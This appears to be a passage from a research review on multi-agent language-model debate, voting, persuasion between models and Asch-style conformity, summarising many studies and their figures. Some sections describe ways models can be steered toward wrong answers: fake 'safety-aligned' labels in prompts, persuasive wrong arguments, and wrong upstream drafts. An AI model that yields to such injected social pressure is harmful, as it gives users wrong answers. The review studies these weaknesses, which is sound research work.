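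Choi and colleagues changed the rules to give right answers more influence. In one version, once a copy gave the right answer, it had to keep it. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic was 68.3%, compared with 50.0% in an ordinary discussion. Applying this rule requires knowing the right answer, so the result only shows how much accuracy could improve. In a practical version, copies that agreed with the majority kept their answers. This raised Qwen's average for a two-round discussion from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below the 76.9% from voting at the start.

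### Giving confident answers more weight

A copy could also give more weight to answers from confident peers. In the example with counts of (2, 1), suppose a right answer comes with high confidence and adds 2 to its count, while a wrong one adds 1. The expected belief in the right answer then rises from 0.667 to 0.700. If wrong answers come with higher confidence instead, it falls to 0.633. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove the general result in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* that the expected belief in the right answer increases if more confident answers are more likely to be right and copies give them more weight.

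Language models tend to be overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues trained theirs to give more accurate confidence scores, from 0 to 10, with their answers. The training rewarded right answers, high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues combined this training with a more varied set of first answers and tested five copies of the same Qwen and Llama models that Choi and colleagues had used. The combination beat the vote in all eight comparisons for each model, by 0.2 to 7.1 points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions not used in the training, Llama's accuracy was 35.2% with the combination and 29.0% with a vote.

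Zhu and colleagues tested whether the confidence scores mattered by training other copies to use their peers' answers without rewarding well-judged confidence. The copies with confidence training did better in 15 of 16 comparisons, though often by less than two points. This supports the theorem, but the main comparison doesn't include a vote among the trained copies. Training may have made each copy better at answering, which would have improved a vote too.

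### Starting from more varied answers

The varied start samples ten answers and gives the discussion the five that differ most. This makes it more likely that at least one starting answer is right. For Qwen, this was the case on 91.0% of questions, compared with 79.2% when the copies simply gave five answers. For Llama, the figure rose from 74.2% to 90.3%.

But choosing answers for variety discards information about how common each one was. Suppose six of ten samples give the right answer and the other four each give a different wrong one. A vote picks the right answer, while a set of five chosen for variety includes it only once. If the copies then count answers without judging them, starting from the varied set makes them less likely to choose the right one.

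The results for the varied start alone fit this concern. The varied start beat the vote on most sets, but on the full 57-subject MMLU collection it scored 2.1 points lower for Qwen and 2.4 for Llama. It also uses ten samples, and a vote on the same budget could have counted all ten. In ordinary discussions, more varied first answers went with larger improvements, but the correlation was at most 0.07, which accounts for about half a per cent of the variation in improvement.

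### When only one model has the right answer

A vote fails whenever the right answer is in the minority, so these are the questions on which discussion has the most to offer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, work out what a discussion gains or loses compared with a vote on the first answers:

gain = *H* × *R* + *N* × *I* − *V* × *L*

Here *V* is the share of questions the vote gets right, and *L* is the fraction of those that the discussion gets wrong. *H* is the share where the vote is wrong but at least one model had the right answer, and *R* is the fraction of those that the discussion gets right. *N* is the share where no model had the right answer, and *I* is the fraction of those that the discussion gets right.

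Suppose the vote is right on 70% of questions, a minority of the models has the right answer on another 12%, and none has it on the remaining 18%. If discussion corrects the group's answer on half of the 12% and on 5% of the 18%, it gains 6.9 points. If it also changes one in ten of the vote's right answers to wrong ones, it loses 7 points and ends up 0.1 points below the vote.

Hu, Tan and colleagues proved a theorem in 2025 that gives conditions under which discussion beats the initial vote. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) contrast this theorem with Choi and colleagues' theorem. Hu and colleagues assume that each response reflects some underlying idea about the problem, and that a model reading the responses calculates how likely each idea is, given everything it has read.

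For example, suppose a right idea and a wrong idea are equally likely at first. Two responses each fit the wrong idea 1.5 times as well as the right one, and a third fits the right idea four times as well as the wrong one. A vote goes two to one for the wrong idea. Multiplying the strengths of the evidence gives odds of 4 to 2.25 in favour of the right idea, or a probability of 64%, because the one strong response outweighs the two weak ones.

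Hu and colleagues' theorem assumes that at least one initial response fits the true idea better than any other idea. It also assumes some mild technical conditions and that, given the underlying idea, a response does not depend further on the question or the earlier discussion. The assumption about earlier discussion is hard to accept after the first round, because models that have read the same messages may repeat them. A reader who treats the repetitions as new evidence will become too confident. The theorem also assumes that models can judge how well an argument fits the truth.

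Zhao and colleagues tested whether models respond to the content of an argument. They took saved discussions in which some first answers were right and some wrong, and gave one model another model's reasoning for either the right answer or a wrong one. They matched the two texts in length and removed every mention of the answer itself. For both Qwen3-4B and OLMo3-7B, and on both sets of questions, the odds of the right answer were on average at least seven times higher after the reasoning for the right answer than after the reasoning for a wrong one. This is the clearest evidence that models respond to content and don't merely count answers, although a short controlled message is easier to assess than a full discussion.

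Whole discussions gave smaller benefits. Zhao and colleagues had four copies of a model discuss questions for five rounds, and compared their answers from round three with a vote over 20 samples. With Qwen3-4B, discussion averaged 74.8% over eight question sets and the vote averaged 71.6%. But most of the difference came from one set of 60 moral questions, on which discussion scored 50% and the vote 30%. Without that set, discussion averaged 78.3% and the vote 77.5%. With OLMo3-7B, discussion averaged 60.1% and the vote 58.2%, but discussion did worse on both sets of mathematics problems.

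Discussion worked better when the copies differed more from each other. Zhao and colleagues made variants of each model by adding a little random noise to its weights, the numbers that determine its output. They chose four variants that together had answered many training questions correctly. Discussion among these variants raised Qwen's average to 77.0%. However, a vote among noisy variants scored 75.5%, which was better than discussion among ordinary copies, so much of the benefit of variety does not require discussion.

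One experiment tested whether the discussion itself helped by having the same final judging step choose an answer at different points in the discussion. Its average score across four groups and five sets of questions was 76.5% on the first answers and 78.5% after three rounds. The discussion seems to have added about two points beyond what a judge could get from the first answers alone. But by then the copies had written 16 responses instead of four, so the comparison doesn't show that discussion was the best use of the extra computation.

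In He's *Minority Sentinel* (2026), three different language models discussed questions from six collections. When they disagreed, the minority was right about a quarter of the time, often enough that overruling the majority in the right cases could improve on a vote. Letting another language model decide when to overrule the majority did more harm than good. A small statistical program trained on records of the discussions was right in 81.2% of the cases where it overturned the vote, and it improved the results on all six collections. The discussions evidently contained useful information about which model was right, but training the program to use it required questions with known answers.

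Yoa and colleagues avoid unnecessary harm by starting a discussion only when a model's confidence seems low. One model answers, and the program checks how much probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer. If the probability was high, the program accepts the answer. Otherwise, the model consults other models one at a time, beginning with a critic.

On 500 mathematics problems, this method scored 87.2% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 86.4% for a vote of seven and 74.8% for an ordinary discussion. It solved only four more problems than the vote, but used about a fifth as many tokens. When Yoa and colleagues ran it five times and took a vote on the answers, it used about as many tokens as the ordinary vote and scored 88.0%. A selective exchange can therefore improve the answers that go into a vote, at least on these problems.

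### What a message can contain

Tran and Kiela's limit on messages is called the data processing inequality: a message cannot hold more information about the answer than the context it was written from. This applies however models weigh answers. The proof is that anyone with the full context could write the same message and then answer from it alone, so the best way of using the full context must be at least as accurate as the best way of using the message.

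In a group discussion, each model usually sees the original question as well as the other models' messages, so it loses no information. If those messages came from equivalent copies of the model answering the same question, they add no information either, and the data processing inequality predicts that discussion will make no difference to an ideal reader. It predicts a possible loss only when a model receives a message instead of the original context, as in many chains. If another model has read a different document or learned different facts in training, its message can supply new information, and the inequality does not rule out an improvement.

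Real models also have limited time to compute, so a message can help even when it adds no information in the technical sense. The number 3,599 determines its prime factors, but telling a model that one factor is 59 saves it a lot of work, since it can then divide to get 61. A good summary of a long document can help in the same way. But a single model could write that summary for itself, so this benefit is a reason to use two models only if the second would find something the first would miss.

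Tran and Kiela also ran their equal-budget tests with larger budgets. In the discussion, two models each gave an answer and criticised the other's before another model combined the results. In another arrangement, several models answered independently and a judge model chose one answer. The table gives average accuracy in per cent across four models and two sets of questions.

| Reasoning tokens | One model | Discussion | Independent answers and a judge |
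|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The single model's lead over the groups almost disappeared as the budget grew. Groups are at a disadvantage on a small budget because they must divide it, which leaves each model little room to reason. At low budgets, discussion was clearly better than choosing among independent answers, but one judge model made that choice, so this is not a comparison with majority voting.

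Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. On the harder set, with a limit of 5,000 tokens, discussion scored 47.0% and the single model 41.9%. The single model had often stopped thinking well before the limit. When Tran and Kiela told it to consider the question's ambiguities before answering, it scored 45.5%, so most of the discussion's advantage seems to have come from getting the model to think for longer.

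Tran and Kiela also looked at where a chain of models lost information. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single model correctly answered 124 questions that the chain got wrong, and the chain correctly answered 72 that the single model got wrong. In 23 of the 124 cases, the right answer had appeared in the chain's reasoning but not in its final answer. The single model lost the right answer in the same way in nine of the 72.

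To find the limit of the argument, the researchers damaged the context. When they replaced 30% of its tokens with random ones, a single Qwen3-30B model still did better than a chain. At 70%, the chain was clearly better, perhaps because its separate steps made it easier to filter out the random tokens. Masking tokens had a similar effect. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, which is much closer to what happens in practice, the single model stayed ahead throughout.

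### Longer tasks

All of these experiments use questions with short answers, but Kim and colleagues studied tasks in which models search the web, use software and act on the results, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. They compared a single model with several arrangements. In the independent arrangement, models worked separately and a program joined their results without comparing them. In the discussion, the models exchanged messages. In the centralised arrangement, a coordinator assigned the work and checked it. The changes in the table are relative to the single model's success rate.

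| Task | Single model's success | Independent | Discussion | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Planning in a game | 56.8% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

Discussion beat independent work on every task in the table. This doesn't mean discussion would beat a vote, because the independent arrangement had no vote or other way to remove mistakes.

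Kim and colleagues report that independent work amplified errors 17.2 times, discussion 7.8 times and a coordinator 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the length of the models' records, how much extra work came from failures of coordination. The rate of failed tasks increased far less, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. For independent work, average success fell from 46.6% to 37.0%, so failures became about 1.18 times as common. The ranking of the three arrangements still makes sense, since a coordinator can catch a mistake before it reaches the final result. But once Kim and colleagues accounted for efficiency and other features of the arrangements, their measure of error amplification no longer helped to predict success.

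They also estimate that extra models stop helping once a single model succeeds on about 45% of tasks, but there are exceptions in both directions. Discussion helped with office tasks even though the single model's success rate was already well above 45%. On a set of command-line tasks, the single model succeeded only 34.4% of the time, yet adding a coordinator lowered the success rate by 19.2%.

Whether the work divides naturally seems to matter more. In financial analysis, one model can read a company's filings while another follows the news and a third looks at the company's operations. In the planning game, a single model could make a wall by looking up the recipe, placing six blocks and crafting the item. A coordinated group assigned one model to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup took a single step and every model could already see the inventory.

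## Who persuades whom when two models disagree

A discussion can only do better or worse than a vote on the first answers if some models switch answers after reading a message. The simplest way to study these switches is to show a model a single disagreeing message from another model. Laustsen and colleagues did this with seven models and 238,682 short texts. They measured how far the message moved the receiving model, regardless of whether the move was an improvement. Other researchers have counted how many switches correct a mistake and how many introduce one.

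### How far one message moves a model

The seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, were Gemma 4B and 27B, Llama 8B and 70B, Qwen 7B and 72B, and GPT-OSS 20B, where B stands for billions of parameters. They classified statements as positive or negative, answered yes-or-no common-sense questions, and classified remarks as literal or sarcastic.

The shift is the change in the probability that a receiver chooses the peer's label after it sees its own answer next to the peer's opposing one. Suppose a receiver alone calls a remark sarcastic with probability 0.1, and a peer argues that it is sarcastic. If the probability rises to 0.8, the shift is 0.7. If it falls to 0, the shift is −0.1, which Laustsen and colleagues call backfire. They average upward shifts into an influence score, from 0 to 1, and downward shifts into a separate backfire score, from −1 to 0. Backfire is possible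 only if the receiver sometimes chose the peer's label on its own, because a probability of zero cannot fall.

Most influence scores were above 0.5. When the peer agreed with the receiver, the receiver changed almost no labels, so being asked again does not explain the shifts. The table shows the scores for each family's largest model as the receiver, first with the other three models as peers and then with a copy of itself.

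| Receiver | Sarcasm | Common sense | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 27B | 0.86 / 0.97 | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.87 / 0.96 |
| Llama 70B | 0.58 / 0.51 | 0.69 / 0.54 | 0.71 / 0.56 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.39 / 0.43 | 0.42 / 0.45 | 0.46 / 0.54 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.14 / 0.67 | 0.42 / 0.57 | 0.65 / 0.79 |

The averages weight rare and common combinations of labels equally, so they do not measure how often a model would switch on a typical text.

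### The receiver matters more than the persuader

Average scores varied almost twice as much between receivers (a standard deviation of 0.19) as between persuaders (0.10). A model could also be both good at persuading and easy to persuade, as Gemma 27B was.

Giving the same answer every time didn't protect a model from influence either. Gemma 27B was almost perfectly consistent on the sarcasm texts when alone (on 99.95% of them according to the paper's text, 97.9% according to its table), yet its overall influence score as a receiver on those texts was 0.89. It was probably consistent more because it defaulted to one label than because it knew the answers. The texts are about evenly split between literal and sarcastic, but Gemma gave 91.6% of them the same label on all ten runs. GPT-OSS, whose answers varied on 58% of the sarcasm texts, was the hardest to influence.

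When a small and a large model from the same family disagreed, the small Gemma and Llama models were at least as persuasive as the large ones. Only the small Qwen model had little effect on the large one. Larger models initially seemed more persuasive mostly because they had a strong effect on their own copies.

Backfires occurred in about 15% of exchanges on sarcasm, 12% on common sense and 7% on sentiment, and in more than 40% for some pairs. In at least one pair, the receiver was apparently sticking to its earlier answer, which it saw in its prompt, rather than reacting against the peer. When Qwen 72B read messages from Llama 70B about sarcasm, its influence score was only 0.13 and its backfire score −0.58. After the researchers removed Qwen's earlier answer from the prompt, the scores became 0.76 and −0.03. Llama's scores hardly changed when they removed its earlier answer.

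Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, also found that whether a model changes its answer depends mostly on the receiving model. They told models to write arguments for wrong options on exam questions, then showed these arguments to models that had answered correctly. Qwen3.5-35B gave up 17.5% of its right answers and Llama-3.1-8B gave up 97.3%. When the arguments came from other models, the receiving model accounted for 76.7% of the variation in these rates and the source of the argument for 12.0%. Larger Qwen models gave up fewer right answers than smaller ones, but Llama-3.3-70B gave up right answers about twice as often as Qwen3.5-9B.

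In this experiment, unlike in Laustsen and colleagues', the models that were hardest to persuade also wrote the most persuasive wrong arguments. Models abandoned 80.8% of their correct answers on moral disputes but 20.9% on elementary mathematics, where they can check an argument by calculating. The researchers had switched off extended reasoning, so the rates may not apply to models that reason at length before answering.

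How often a model changes its verdict may have little to do with what its peers write. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that seven models changed between 0.7% and 26.1% of their verdicts after seeing the others' opinions. When random opinions replaced the real ones, the models' ranking by how often they switched stayed almost the same.

### Whether right answers persuade more than wrong ones

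A model that yields easily could still benefit if its peers were usually right. In the experiment by Laustsen and colleagues, exchanges improved performance most on sarcasm, the hardest task, but generally lowered it on sentiment, the easiest.

In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model draft an answer and pass it to a second model, the receiver, which also had the documents or database needed to check it. Five receivers, tested on five sets of questions, could answer 2,667 items correctly from this evidence alone. After reading the draft, they got 297 of these (11.1%) wrong, and the rate reached 32% in the worst combination of receiver and question set. In 77 of 82 cases the researchers examined, the receiver had adopted the exact wrong answer in the draft. Receivers lost far fewer correct answers when they made a second attempt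 without seeing a draft. On database queries, GPT-4o-mini lost 17 correct answers with the draft and two without it.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, counted changes in both directions. Five copies of GPT-4o answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Where they disagreed, each copy answered again under three separate conditions: with no new information, with the others' answers alone, and with the others' answers and reasoning. This gave 5,200 cases, one for each copy on each question. With no new information, the copy still changed its answer in 37% of cases.

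In the remaining cases, the copies adopted another copy's answer 960 times after seeing answers without reasoning. Of these switches, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. In another 487 cases, the copies switched only after seeing the reasoning. Of these, 146 went from wrong to right, 166 from right to wrong, and 175 from one wrong answer to another.

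These counts understate how persuasive right answers are, because a copy can adopt the right answer only if a peer has given it. In about half of the cases where a copy had a stable wrong answer, no peer had given the right one. Hao and colleagues therefore compared right answers with wrong ones that at least one peer could have corrected, and adjusted for how many peers supported the receiver. By this measure, right answers persuaded more often than wrong ones. El and colleagues found a similar difference in their simulated communities.

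Two other papers report how often answers changed in ordinary group discussions. In *HCP-MAD* (2026), 14.85% of all answers to MMLU questions went from right to wrong and 6.11% from wrong to right. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) tracked the majority answer among three copies of GLM-4.6 on 200 questions. Discussion overturned 6 of the 152 majority answers that were initially right and corrected 5 of the 48 that were initially wrong.

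In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) tested four small models with invented answers from six peers who all agreed, so group pressure also affects the results. The table converts the figures from all four papers into comparable rates.

| Exchange | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues, bare answers | 24.4% | 33.1% |
| Hao and colleagues, with reasoning | 32.1% | 40.4% |
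| *HCP-MAD*, ordinary discussion | 18.2% | 33.3% |
| *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, majorities | 3.9% | 10.4% |
| Qu and colleagues, six peers who agree | 62.9% | 51.5% |

In every row but the last, a wrong answer was more likely to change to a right one than the reverse. Discussion can still lower accuracy, because a capable model starts with many more right answers than wrong ones. In the *HCP-MAD* discussions, about 82% of the first answers were right. Changing 18.2% of those to wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.9 points, while correcting a third of the wrong answers raised it by only 6.1. At these rates, discussion would reduce accuracy whenever more than about 65% of the first answers were right.

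Qu and colleagues conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct. They compare the unanimous groups with mixed ones, in which models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers and corrected 32.7% of their wrong ones. But in the mixed groups, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. This baseline already favours the right answer, so it leaves less room for improvement and more for harm. The questions a model first gets wrong are also likely to be harder, and seeing only an answer doesn't help the model with them.

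*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) reports that answers changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right in groups of three drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The paper shows the counts only in charts. Compared with a vote on the first answers, discussion lowered accuracy in all ten groups on common-sense questions and in seven of ten on MMLU. The largest loss was 12 points, for one Llama and two Mistral models on MMLU. On grade-school word problems, six of the ten groups improved.

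### The effect of an explanation

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, separated the effect of a peer's answer from that of its reasoning. They measured the ratio of the probability of the peer's answer to that of the receiver's own earlier answer. For Qwen3.5-9B, the peer's answer alone multiplied this ratio by about 1.8 on average, and reasoning without the final answer multiplied it by about 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, reasoning accounted for 69% of the combined effect for Qwen and 60% for Gemma-4-E4B.

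Plausible explanations also make models more likely to adopt wrong answers. Hao and colleagues tested this on questions chosen because models were likely to be misled. GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer 64.4% of the time without an explanation and 87.0% with a plausible one. The rate rose from 20.0% to 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23.4% to 54.4% for Qwen3-Plus. When the explanation was generic text that didn't help solve the problem, GPT-4o was still more likely to adopt the wrong answer than with no explanation (78.2%), but DeepSeek was less likely to do so (11.8%). The explanations were longer than the bare answers, so length may account for some of the difference. However, Nikeghbal and colleagues found that wrong arguments of one sentence and of ten were, on average, about equally persuasive.

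Changing only a message's stated conclusion can change the receiver's answer. Gong and colleagues edited the final answer and one sentence of a message, left the rest of its reasoning intact, and found a significant effect in four of nine combinations of receiver and task. In those four, the receivers evidently did not rely on the reasoning alone.

Receivers also often settle on the new answer before writing their own reasoning. Batra and colleagues interrupted models that were about to change their answers and made them answer immediately after reading their peers' messages. Qwen already gave its eventual new answer 65.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% when it reconsidered without peers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 52.4% and 35.4%. The reasoning in the transcript may therefore justify a switch that had in effect already happened.

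The supposed author of a message can also affect how persuasive it is. When Batra and colleagues presented a peer's text as the receiver's own earlier answer, the ratio in favour of that text rose by a factor of about two to four, depending on the model. Describing a peer's record on similar questions as good rather than poor had a larger effect than calling the peer a professor rather than an ordinary member of the public. Gong and colleagues found no clear difference between a message from a teammate and the same message labelled "unverified tool output", perhaps because the label gives no information about how often the tool has been right.

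### Training models to switch only when they should

Prompts have not stopped models from giving up right answers. Wynn and colleagues told models that they would receive a payoff only for correct answers, and the models gave up right answers about as often as before, in many cases more often. Hao and colleagues encouraged independence in the copies most likely to switch, which reduced harmful switches by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1. Withholding messages can also block helpful influence. Gong and colleagues found that removing wrong messages recovered some of the lost accuracy, but removing right ones lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 points.

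Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models both to resist wrong answers and to accept right ones. They had Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B discuss trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn, so each conversation branched into a tree. A reply got a point if it gave the right answer, plus all the points of the replies that followed from it. Even a reply with no answer in it, such as "I disagree", could score well if it led to right answers later. Training then made higher-scoring replies more likely than lower-scoring alternatives, using equal numbers of examples of resisting and accepting.

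The test used new conversations in which the other model was right half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers for Llama-3.1-70B.

| Training | Peer wrong | Peer right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| Accepting only | 41.7 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| Resisting only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 |
| Both | 80.4 | 68.7 | 74.6 |

In one conversation about the 1966 World Cup final, the model said that only Geoff Hurst scored for England, and its peer correctly replied that Martin Peters also scored. The version trained only to resist persuasion rejected the correction, while the version trained both to resist and to accept persuasion accepted it. Some runs of resistance training produced models that refused to answer at all, which explains the low score when the peer was wrong. Balanced training did not improve both skills in every model. Mistral-7B became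 much better at keeping right answers but slightly worse at accepting corrections.

Training also helped when the 70B model discussed trivia with an untrained 8B model. Before training, their accuracy was 8.7 points lower when the larger model answered first, because it was also the first to respond to the smaller model's answer. Balanced training removed most of this gap and raised average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2%. But when the larger model went first, its accuracy was still 2.1 points lower after the discussion than before.

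Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried to predict when the 8B version would switch answers, to see what the trained models had learned. They correctly predicted 95.9% of its decisions using only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. It had learned to choose whichever answer it rated more plausible, which works only when that answer is right.

Later researchers built the exchange into training. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) compares training with and without the peers' answers in the prompt. Including them improved individual accuracy after discussion in seven of eight cases and majority-vote accuracy in six. In one mathematics case, individual accuracy was 57.8% with the peers' answers and 51.5% without. These scores don't show whether the models became better at accepting corrections or at resisting errors.

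*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) trains a model to discuss word problems with a partner that learns to mislead it. A model trained only with such partners could do well by ignoring them all. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) has a single model answer a question, argue against its answer whether or not it was right, and then decide whether to keep it. A program rewards both the first answer and the final decision for being correct, so the model can't do best by always yielding or always holding firm. The objections earn no reward, so training doesn't encourage the model to make them easier to rebut.

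## How models respond to a majority

A single message from another model is often enough to change a model's answer. When several peers give the same answer, their agreement can influence a model even if none of them gives a reason. Psychologists have studied this situation in people since the 1950s, and researchers have adapted their best-known experiment to measure conformity in language models. Conformity means giving up one's own answer for the group's.

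### Asch's experiment

In 1951, the psychologist Solomon Asch put a volunteer in a room with seven to nine people who were secretly working for him. He showed them a line and asked each person which of three other lines had the same length. The answer was obvious, but in some trials all of Asch's helpers gave the same wrong answer before the volunteer spoke. In those trials, volunteers gave that answer too about 32% of the time. When one helper gave the right answer, the rate fell to about 5.5%.

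*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) reports a similar test of 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. One of the nine tasks was a text version of Asch's, with rows of equals signs for lines. The others were multiple-choice questions, mostly about science and logic. Each model first answered alone, and the researchers kept only the questions it got right. They then asked each of these questions again in a new conversation, after a list of answers attributed to seven other participants. All seven answers were the same wrong letter, without explanation. The researchers wrote these answers themselves so that every model faced the same pressure.

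On average, the models switched to the group's answer 13.3% of the time. Llama-3.2-3B did so 40.8% of the time, and no other model exceeded 16.9%. Most models conformed more on tasks that were harder for them. When the researchers told the models to reason before answering, the average fell to 6.7%.

These rates are hard to compare with Asch's because his volunteers could see the right answer, while a small model may have picked the right letter by luck. Switching away from a lucky guess is not evidence that the model abandoned a correct judgment. On the line task, the models with up to four billion parameters were right 48% of the time alone, compared with 33% for random guessing.

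### Groups and allies

People conform more to members of their own group. In a 1990 version of Asch's experiment, the conformity rate was 58% when the others belonged to the volunteer's group and 8% when they were outsiders. Soffer and colleagues tested this in language models by adding a sentence about groups to the model's prompt and a label to each participant's answer. They used three pairs of groups: Group Blue and Group Green, AI assistants and humans, and the model's own family and GPT models.

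Averaged over the three divisions, the models conformed to their own group 16.7% of the time and to outsiders 7.6% of the time. The effect was largest for the meaningless colours, where models conformed to a majority of the other colour only 4.2% of the time. Human majorities were an exception, as models followed them 11.8% of the time, which is not significantly different from the rate for unlabelled participants. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to take people's views seriously, or that models assume unlabelled participants are human.

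Unlike in Asch's experiments, having an ally did not reduce average conformity. When one of the seven unlabelled participants gave the right answer, conformity went from 13.3% to 14.1%, a difference that could be chance. The four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed slightly less, while five smaller ones conformed more. The smallest models' conformity fell little until the wrong answer was outnumbered. They chose that answer 27.8% of the time with no ally, 25.2% with two allies and 3.5% with four.

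With labels, the result depended on the ally's group. The table gives conformity in per cent, first when the models answered immediately and then when they reasoned before answering.

| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own group | 16.7 / 8.1 | 16.4 / 7.1 | 21.4 / 8.0 |
| Other group | 7.6 / 5.6 | 5.2 / 3.9 | 8.3 / 5.3 |

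A participant who gave the right answer made almost no difference if it was in the same group as the majority. But when a model in Group Blue faced a wrong Blue majority, a correct Green participant made the model more likely to choose the wrong answer. When the majority was Green, a correct Blue participant made the model less likely to follow it. A participant from the other group may draw attention to the labels. If all seven participants have the same label, the label does not distinguish between their answers, but one participant with a different label turns the question into a choice between two groups.

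Claims about safety had an even stronger effect. When Soffer and colleagues described both the model and the wrong majority as safety-aligned or safety-audited, conformity rose to 23.5%. It rose to 35.8% when they added an ally that answered correctly but lacked this credential. The credential was only a phrase in the prompt, so anyone able to write the labels could influence the result. Having the model reason before answering removed most of the effects of group labels, but they did not test this with the safety credentials.

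### Frontier models and plausible alternatives

In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They asked each question 100 times, rather than asking many questions once, to see how the whole distribution of answers changed.

The models filled in a missing word in each of ten sentences. In one about the destruction of a rainforest, GPT-6 Luna most often chose "relentless". The researchers then offered four words and focused on two of them. Each model chose alone, then again after reading the answers of up to ten invented participants, who all picked whichever of the two words the model had chosen less often.

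When both words were among the model's own frequent answers, ten participants increased the share of the less frequent one by 49 percentage points on average. One participant increased it by 22 points, and going from five participants to ten made little difference. The researchers also paired the model's most frequent word with words it had never written. The increase was 30 points when the new word kept nearly the same meaning and 24 when it kept some of it. When the new word changed the meaning of the sentence, there was no increase, even with ten participants.

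The experiment suggests that a group has most influence when a model has several plausible answers, which fits the finding that the smaller models conformed more on hard tasks. It does not show that frontier models give up clearly correct answers, because more than one word fits these blanks. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou think someone could lead a model to an answer far from its original one through a series of small, plausible steps, but they did not test this.

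### Resisting wrong peers and accepting right ones

Following a majority can be sensible. Suppose a model is 90% sure of one of two answers, and seven independent peers, each right 70% of the time, all choose the other. The odds in favour of the model's answer were 9 to 1, but the peers' agreement is (0.7/0.3)⁷, or about 377, times more likely if they are right than if they are wrong. The probability that the model's answer is correct falls to about 2%. In a test where the peers are always wrong, every switch counts as a failure, so a model that always ignored its peers would get a perfect score.

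In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) measured resistance and receptivity in 23 open-weight models. Resistance is the percentage of right answers a model keeps when all its peers give the same wrong answer. Receptivity is the percentage of wrong answers it corrects when all its peers give the right one. The questions came from MMLU, the harder science collection GPQA, and SimpleQA, which asks for short facts without offering options.

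| Questions | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 74.9% | 59.6% |
| GPQA | 41.1% | 70.0% |
| SimpleQA | 17.8% | 94.3% |

On all three, a unanimous group corrected wrong answers more often than it overturned right ones, whereas Qu and colleagues had found the opposite in four small models. The models conformed most on questions where they had little means of checking an answer. In MMLU, they conformed much more in subjects where they were less accurate. The number of active parameters did not predict which models conformed.

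To try to exclude lucky guesses, Hussain and Nielbo also looked at right answers that a model had kept when one peer disagreed. Four wrong peers still overturned 14.7% of these answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

A correct dissenter reduced conformity on MMLU from 22.8% to 15.3% in this experiment. The models all had at least 14 billion parameters, and the groups were smaller than those of Soffer and colleagues, so one dissenter made up a larger share of the group. Both differences could explain why the dissenter had a larger effect here.

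The researchers then tested six remedies. Five change the prompt but still require an immediate answer. One of these, Devil's Advocate, adds a peer with a different wrong answer. Another, Anchored Reconsideration, tells the model to judge the question on its merits and to change its answer only for a reason it can name. The sixth has the model reason step by step before answering. The table shows the change in resistance, then the change in receptivity, both in percentage points.

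| Remedy | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 / −3.7 | −0.7 / −3.7 | +0.1 / −1.0 |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 / −5.8 | +3.9 / −5.4 | +1.8 / −0.5 |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5 / −9.5 | +8.0 / −10.8 | +5.4 / −6.4 |
| Reflection | +7.9 / −15.3 | +8.3 / −16.0 | +10.0 / −8.0 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 / −10.7 | +4.6 / −11.2 | +5.1 / −5.6 |
| Reasoning first | +2.6 / +2.2 | +4.7 / −10.0 | +5.9 / −7.3 |

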